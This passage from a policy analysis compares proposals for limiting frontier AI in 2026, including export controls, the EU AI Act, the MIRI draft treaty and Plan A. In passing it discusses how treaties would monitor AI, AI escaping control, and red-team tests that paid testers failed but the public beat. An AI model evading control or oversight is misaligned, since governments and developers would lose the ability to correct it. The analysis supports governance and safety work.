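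The Act applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, so it partly substitutes for an international agency. Its weak point is that it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, because that model is not on the European market.

### Restraining them

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They promised the British and South Korean governments that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is a conditional pause that both American and Chinese companies have signed. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether it has crossed them. OpenAI's separate promise to halt had the same defect.

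Trump and Xi appear to have agreed on a different kind of restraint in Shenzhen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an understanding that neither country will launch a major military operation without human involvement. Biden and Xi had said something similar about nuclear weapons in November 2024. The new agreement is broader, but "major" is vague, outsiders can't easily check whether a human made a decision, and the Chinese account of the meeting includes only a general remark by Xi about human control. The agreement restricts how militaries use AI and doesn't limit which models companies can train.

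American export controls, rather than any agreement, are the strongest restraint now in force. They limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and the Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. The new rules also cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent says that the H200, which he calls Nvidia's second-tier chip, is still the best that China may buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the large disputes that the summit left open.

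The controls probably slow frontier development in China, where computing power is the main shortage. But the United States imposes them on China while its own companies continue at full speed, so they widen the gap between the two countries without slowing the leader. They also give China a reason to suspect that any American proposal for a joint limit is another way to hold it back.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it can do | Effect on pace |
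|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | Publish findings | None |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members | Hold discussions | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and states that join it | Share technology, align standards | None |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Compare risks and testing methods | None |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Send alerts | None |
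| White House Accord | Six American companies | Audit controls, reporting to the company's board | None directly |
| EU AI Act | 27 states; companies that sell there | Require tests, fine companies, restrict models | Can delay sales in Europe |
| Seoul commitments | Companies in several countries | Halt a model, if its developer so decides | Small so far |
| US export controls | The United States alone | Deny chips and rented computing power | Probably slows China |

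### Why governments take these positions

One of the American government's reasons for rejecting global rules is economic. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a meeting of partner countries in Washington. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes his view that governments should approach AI mainly "through the lens of opportunity", not restriction. He wanted countries to cooperate as free-market economies and to judge their independence by whether they can contribute to the next breakthrough.

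Another reason is security. Bessent argues that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also said the technology has harmful elements that need careful management.

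Kratsios's objection to global governance rules out an agency with authority over American companies, but not a deal between two governments. The administration has made such deals on incidents and military decisions. The wish to stay ahead counts against any slowdown unless China slows too. On paper, a bilateral limit therefore fits American policy slightly better than a UN agency does, but only if the president comes to believe that racing is more dangerous for the United States than having neither country win.

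China supports international rules in general terms. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China's stated reasons are that AI's risks cross borders and that every country should share in the benefits. It also has its own interest in working through the UN, where it holds a veto and can usually count on the support of many developing countries. Common rules might also make it harder for Washington to justify export controls.

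China's position has required no concessions from it so far, because American opposition means that nobody has asked it to admit inspectors. None of these statements offers to slow Chinese development. A limit set at the frontier would bind American companies first, which might suit China, but a freeze on computing capacity would make China's disadvantage in computing permanent. China's support for governance is therefore little evidence of which limits it would accept, and the United States could find out only by proposing one.

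European governments have different incentives because Europe has few frontier developers. It would lose less from a slowdown, while an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory could still harm its citizens. France's argument at the Security Council and the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call for an institution both reflect this risk. But France has its own leading AI company, Mistral, and neither France nor Britain signed the Nordic text at its launch.

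Many developing countries worry at least as much about access. In September, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier, and equitable access was a prominent theme alongside control and accountability. Part of their grievance is that they have been left out of AI governance. In 2024, Guterres's advisers looked at seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none of them.

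A limit on frontier training alone would have little effect on these countries, because they do not train frontier models. They have more to fear from a system that decides who may own advanced chips, which could lock in today's order as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear weapons. Kenya and South Africa backed the Nordic call, so countries concerned about access can still support oversight. But that concern suggests their support would depend on a guarantee that they can keep using AI and eventually build it.

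### What the public wants

Americans are more worried about the pace of AI development than their government is. In a poll published on 8 October 2026 by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast", which is unusual when the president has taken a side on the question.

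The poll is weaker evidence for any particular limit. Someone who says that AI is developing too fast may be thinking of chatbots in schools or a colleague's lost job. Those concerns are about the spread of AI use, which most frontier limits would not restrict. People who agree about the pace may also disagree about whether they would accept more expensive services or a smaller lead over China in exchange for a limit. The poll also covers only the United States, and a coordinated limit would need China's consent too. It does show that an American politician who proposed a slowdown would start with a large bipartisan audience.

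### Which steps could lead to a limit

Guterres set his one-year deadline for a framework in a speech in Barbados in late November. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) says he wants the framework to be "globally inclusive". Including everyone would address the complaint of the 118 countries, but it would also let more governments delay the text.

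The UN took 22 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first meeting of a forum with no powers. According to figures Anthropic cites, the length of the software tasks its models can complete grew eightfold in the year to March 2026. At that rate, it would grow about 45-fold in 22 months, so a framework would do better to include a procedure for revising thresholds than to set permanent ones.

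Some existing arrangements could support a limit sooner. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects is probably the most useful, though he didn't offer it for that purpose. If American and Chinese officials ran the same tests and trusted the results, they would have the common measure of what a model can do that a joint capability threshold or speed limit would need. They could begin with public models to avoid exposing secrets.

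The EU's notification rule could become the register of large training runs that inspectors would need. Companies already have to count their training compute to know whether they have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and other governments could ask for the same figure. But the Commission would have to share what it learns, and the rule would have to cover models that companies use only internally.

The US accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. A statute could require auditors to report to a government agency and to record how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. Regulators could then tell whether a company was keeping to a cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common safety standards, and they might be able to use those meetings to negotiate the pace of development. However, the president's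 signature does not exempt the meetings from antitrust law.

The Statement on Superintelligence does not say who would judge whether scientists agree that superintelligence is safe to build. The UN panel could take on this task within its mandate, because it could report on scientific opinion without prescribing a policy. However, a government that disliked the answer could ignore it.

All of these steps would require a decision that no government has yet made. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they have a tariff truce to settle. They could also define what counts as a reportable AI incident. That would not slow AI development, but each country would have some chance of catching the other's failure to report an incident, because it might discover on its own that an AI had entered its systems.

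## The two approaches compared, and treaties that join them

If Trump and Xi define a reportable AI incident in Miami, each government will learn more about what goes wrong in the other's laboratories, but companies will continue at their present pace. A ceiling on training compute would slow companies down, but neither government would learn much about how carefully they handle the models they already have. The table compares a coordinated limit and an international agency, each without the other.

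| | Coordinated limit | International agency |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | How fast or how far developers build new models | How carefully developers test, secure and release models |
| Harms it addresses | Dangers of models nobody has built yet, and some later job losses | Careless testing, weak security, products that are unsafe for children |
| Who must join | The United States and China, then anyone else who could reach the frontier | Any group of states, though it can do little about the frontier without those two |
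| How much checking it needs | A lot: chips, data centres and sometimes research | As much as its members allow |
| Time to set up | Weeks of talks once leaders want it; months or years for full checks | Months for an expert panel; years for an inspectorate |
| How it ends | On a date, when a condition holds, or when a party leaves | It rarely does; members change its duties |
| How it fails | Secret cheating, an outsider, or a sudden jump afterwards | Companies show it too little, or governments ignore it |

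The entries on timing reflect that a limit can be agreed quickly, even though it demands more of a state than an agency does. In July 1963, after years of failed talks on a wider ban, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, without creating an agency. As Scher and colleagues point out, the treaty left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. Each government gave up only the tests that others could detect from outside its borders. Governments could also check a cap on new data centres from outside, but not a limit on research.

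Amodei expects the opposite order. Huamani and Chan report his ranking of possible agreements with China. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still, and a full pause would be hardest. He argues a speed limit "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". His ranking makes sense if the main obstacle is how much each side gives up. But the current US government has made deals with Beijing while rejecting global bodies, so a standards body might prove harder than he thinks.

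A limit that leaves out China could increase the world's risk of catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader delays using each new model for research while the follower keeps racing, the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe falls, but the world's total risk rises. The delay has the most effect late in the process, when models are strongest and the follower can catch up. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, but the result is a reason for caution about a waiting period that applies only to the United States.

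### A model that surprises its maker

A company could train a model within every agreed limit and find it far more capable than predicted. A ceiling on training compute would offer no further protection, because the company obeyed it. Amodei's waiting period would help more, but a company that nobody is monitoring has good reason to call the model a minor improvement and skip the wait.

An agency with evaluators inside the company would probably find out within days. It could warn governments and, under the Nordic leaders' plan, call them to a meeting. Meanwhile, the company could put thousands of copies of the model to work on the next one. If testing takes 20 days and arranging the meeting takes another 25, the governments meet after 45 days of research at the new speed. With a 60-day wait in force, they meet 15 days before that research is allowed to begin.

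### A large data centre outside the agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a state that has not signed a compute limit. The state was once far behind but now has enough chips to train a model at the limit and has started building a site for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12 months. Finke therefore recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, so that they can resume development before the outsider overtakes them.

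This protects the members, but it ends the slowdown. Governments that agree to a limit without creating an agency have other options, such as refusing to sell chips to the outsider. They also have some time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing a halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

An agency without a limit is weak here for a different reason. Its inspectors have no right to enter a country that has not joined, and a large data centre there breaks no rule if American and Chinese companies are building them too. The agency could offer that country access to technology in return for inspections, which is how the IAEA began. That might make the data centre safer, but it would leave one more country competing to develop frontier AI.

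A member that cheats in secret creates the same danger, and Gan calculates how long the others have to respond. In his example, about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from learning what the leader has done, so it needs 12 months rather than six to catch a leader that has stopped. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner. If it starts two years into the pause, it needs only 5.7 months.

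The less time the others have to respond, the more they must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. With Gan's numbers, monitoring costs them more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. A joint inspectorate would therefore help a pause last if it made monitoring cheaper. A cap on chip production would presumably help too, because the growing stock of chips shortens the time to respond.

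### A danger that proves smaller than feared

If a limit on frontier AI turns out to be unnecessary, the harm grows each year it stays in place, because cures and other benefits arrive late. Setting up an agency that turns out to be unnecessary would do little harm. Companies would have paid for some audits they didn't need, and the agency's records would help to show this.

It may be hard to discover that a limit is a mistake, because if nobody builds the models people fear, nobody learns whether they would have been dangerous. Finke considers using the absence of AI accidents as a signal that the limit can end, but accidents with permitted models reveal little about stronger ones. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident deliberately.

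A technical test would be more precise, but it might give the wrong answer. Finke describes a case in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking an AI system. They sometimes got harmful answers, but no tester got them for all ten test questions. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first test, governments would have relaxed the limit on false evidence.

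Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None gave specific criteria for when the whole treaty had achieved its purpose and should end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave. An AI limit therefore needs a body that both sides trust to judge when the danger has passed, which arms control has seldom provided. An agency created before the limit would have had time to earn that trust.

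### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) closely combines the two approaches. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) States would set up one secure laboratory and prohibit everyone else from training models with more than a certain amount of computation. The prohibition would keep the laboratory from being just another competitor, while the laboratory would allow research on the most advanced systems to continue.

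In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed that the laboratory have an isolated network, security clearances and strict rules on access, and argued that it would bring powerful AI under democratic oversight. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, another paper they wrote that year, drafted a treaty under which states would first ban training above a compute threshold and then negotiate to create an agency to enforce the ban.

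MAGIC handles the surprising model well, because the model would emerge in a building that governments control, where nobody would have a commercial reason to hide it. But the United States and China would have to put their best researchers in one place and agree on who directs them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares such schemes with the Baruch Plan and finds that they face some of the same obstacles. A single laboratory would also be an extremely valuable target for thieves.

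*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti's campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes three phases. In the first, countries set up national laws and regulators meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing the national measures. These include a commission that sets limits on computation and a joint laboratory much like MAGIC. In the third, people develop powerful AI that they can control.

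Starting with national laws avoids waiting for a treaty, and the first penalties would come from national courts and regulators. But whichever country legislates first risks its rivals not following. The plan also needs regulators that can block their own government's projects, which is difficult anywhere when the project is military, and especially in a one-party state such as China.

### A treaty with a trigger

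In November 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a TIME article. The treaty builds on "if-then commitments", conditional promises like Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause. Bengio and others had recommended such commitments for companies. Under the treaty, states would promise to halt unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping control. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the members should include at least the United States and China.

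Scholefield and colleagues (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed requiring developers above a compute threshold to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

This treaty would do little harm if the danger proved overstated, since the pause would never begin. It would deal less well with a model that proved unexpectedly dangerous. The institutes could react only after the company had trained the model, when somebody might already have stolen or used it. For this reason, Scher and colleagues reject waiting. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a limit has to come early and err on the side of caution.

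Supporters of a trigger could reply that politicians will accept a burdensome limit only once they see the danger. The July attack on Hugging Face showed them much of that danger, and governments still did not pause AI development. A treaty signed beforehand might have led to a pause, but only if the American and Chinese institutes had agreed that the risk was unacceptable.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much more detailed draft, which sets limits far below today's frontier.

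| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |

People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. A site with enough chips (29,000) to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in one day, so occasional inspections would not be enough. The draft therefore requires every group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a registered, continuously monitored facility. Sixteen chips would take about two years to reach the prohibited level.

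An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body below it would register chips, review training plans and keep a list of approved methods. If a permitted training run produced a surprising model, the technical body could order a pause. Its director could also immediately lower the compute thresholds for everyone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it.

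Under the MIRI draft, a country that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips. If other measures failed or would take too long, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a project aimed at superintelligence. These include hacking the project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries outside the agreement could also be targets, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. The draft would have members stop a data centre outside the agreement, whereas Finke would let members leave so they can stay ahead of it. A member that wanted to leave the MIRI agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

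The draft's inspection rules have a serious weakness. A member can ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. But both council members, the United States and China, must first approve the inspection, even when one of them is the suspect. Each could therefore block inspections on its own territory, so surprise inspections would mainly affect other members. The two countries would still have inspectors at each other's declared sites, as well as their own intelligence agencies.

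The draft is also dated. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, inspectors would have to control how companies use existing models as well as what they train. In 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to require this. METR's October 2026 report on Anthropic makes that view much harder to maintain. The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 still calls the agreement technically sufficient "if implemented today", though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that progress in AI could weaken it.

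An earlier version, on the website If Anyone Builds It, relied more on a central international body. The November draft gave more of the power to the two governments. It also added the list of approved methods and six stages, which begin with a joint declaration and exchanges of information. The secure communication channel in the second stage resembles the new US–China incident channel. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, condensed the text for a wider audience. A month later Scher examined how to verify the ban on research but left open which research to ban, a question scientists would want answered before their governments signed.

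Someone could accept MIRI's view of the danger and still doubt that a treaty is the right remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the 2025 book that the earlier draft accompanied argues far more fully for the danger than for a treaty as the best way to avert catastrophe, or for adopting one now.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July, contains the most prominent new combined plan of 2026. Its "Plan A" scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres and open up their research. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group also wants to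 spread power across more companies and countries.

Plan A is far more permissive than the MIRI draft because it lets development continue for years under joint supervision. In the plan's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. Semafor reports that people who want faster progress have criticised the plan for assuming that superintelligence would destroy humanity.

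The dates are a bigger problem, because by November the group expected automated AI researchers in 2027, two years before governments reach an agreement in its scenario. The five-year pause is also much longer than the 19 months in Gan's main example, or the 32 months with cheaper monitoring. His assumptions could easily be wrong, but if they hold, Plan A would need much better monitoring, a faster response to cheating, or a halt to the growth in chips.

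| Draft | What sets off a halt | Who decides | Who may build frontier AI meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, 2023 | Joining the agreement | Member states | One joint laboratory |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | National laws | Governments, later an international commission | Nobody may build superintelligence for 20 years |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2024 | A finding of unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | Companies, until the finding |
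| MIRI, 2025 | Joining the agreement | The United States and China | Nobody |
| Plan A, 2026 | AI as good as top human experts | The United States and China | Companies under supervision, except from 2035 to 2040 |

### Would incumbents write the rules?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company shapes rules to protect itself from competition. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar accusation, but while Sacks generally favours light regulation, Karpf wants the government to do more and the industry to have less influence over how it does so.

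Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but he thinks all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company would drop them if they hindered it. He is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse in 2001. METR refuses money from AI companies, which removes one source of influence but doesn't stop evaluators from hoping for a job. An international agency would have the same problem unless it paid very well or barred its staff from joining the companies they had inspected.

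Whether a limit protects incumbents depends on its form. If compliance cost $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $500 million would spend 20%. Amodei's plan largely avoids this problem by exempting companies well behind the frontier. His waiting period also restricts the leader most, because a rival that is catching up can keep using its older models.

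A strict ban could protect incumbents more. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Their owners could keep selling access to them, but no newcomer could train a competitor. Open-weight models would reduce this advantage, since anyone with chips in a monitored facility could run one.

Legislators or governments would make the final decision on a law or treaty, which partly answers Aidan Gomez's objection that a few companies would write the rules. But they would still depend heavily on the companies for information, at least until public agencies had their own experts and test results.

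### Could somebody abuse the authority?

Scher and colleagues accept that a system for tracking chips, training runs and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they say, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They would reduce the risk of abuse through shared control, narrow powers and transparency. Their argument is strong for anyone who thinks superintelligence is near. It is weaker for anyone who doubts this, because they would have to accept surveillance to prevent a monopoly that might never arise.

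The MIRI draft's rules on the use of force could also be abused. A member could bomb a data centre and explain why afterwards. The Executive Council would then review the attack, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes giving every participating country significant power to monitor and halt dangerous AI anywhere. That would make it harder for one government to capture the system, but easier for one government to misuse it. If each of 30 countries independently had a 2% chance of misusing the power in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is

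1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

If three countries had to act together, the figure would fall to about 2%. But waiting for three governments to decide might delay the response to a real emergency.

### Would poorer countries be locked out?

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent, while other members could only make recommendations. Both countries, as council members, would also have to approve any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, so either could stop another country from building up its own industry with imported machines. A country that stayed out would lose access to AI chips, so joining might be the better option but would hardly be a free choice.

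In return, the draft would let members run AI in monitored facilities, train small models without permission and ask for exemptions in fields such as medicine. A halt at the frontier would also stop the leading countries from pulling further ahead. These terms could be better than the race for a country that mainly wants to use AI, but they are much worse for one that hopes to develop its own.

Other states could join the council, but each new veto would make urgent decisions harder. As a compromise, the two leading powers could decide on emergency limits, while all members vote on access to chips and services, where a delay of some months matters less. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why promises to the other members have to be specific. It promised other states help with civilian technology and obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, and many states feel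 the nuclear powers never met their obligations.

### Would anyone lift the limits?

The nuclear treaty was also meant to be temporary. Its original term was 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Few people regret the extension, because nuclear weapons remained dangerous. But a permanent limit on AI could be a serious mistake if researchers learned how to build AI safely.

The MIRI agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. In an online discussion, *New report*, one participant objected that the agreement lacks an exit plan, and another replied that it creates a body that can change the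 rules. The reply is correct, but either council member could block a change. A government that was behind in AI, or had grown used to the extra powers, might prefer to keep the limits.

Finke would have the limit expire by default. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, the limit would end unless they chose to extend it by two years. This prevents one government from prolonging the limit, but it also lets one government end it by refusing to agree. Developers that expected this would prepare to expand as soon as the five years were over.
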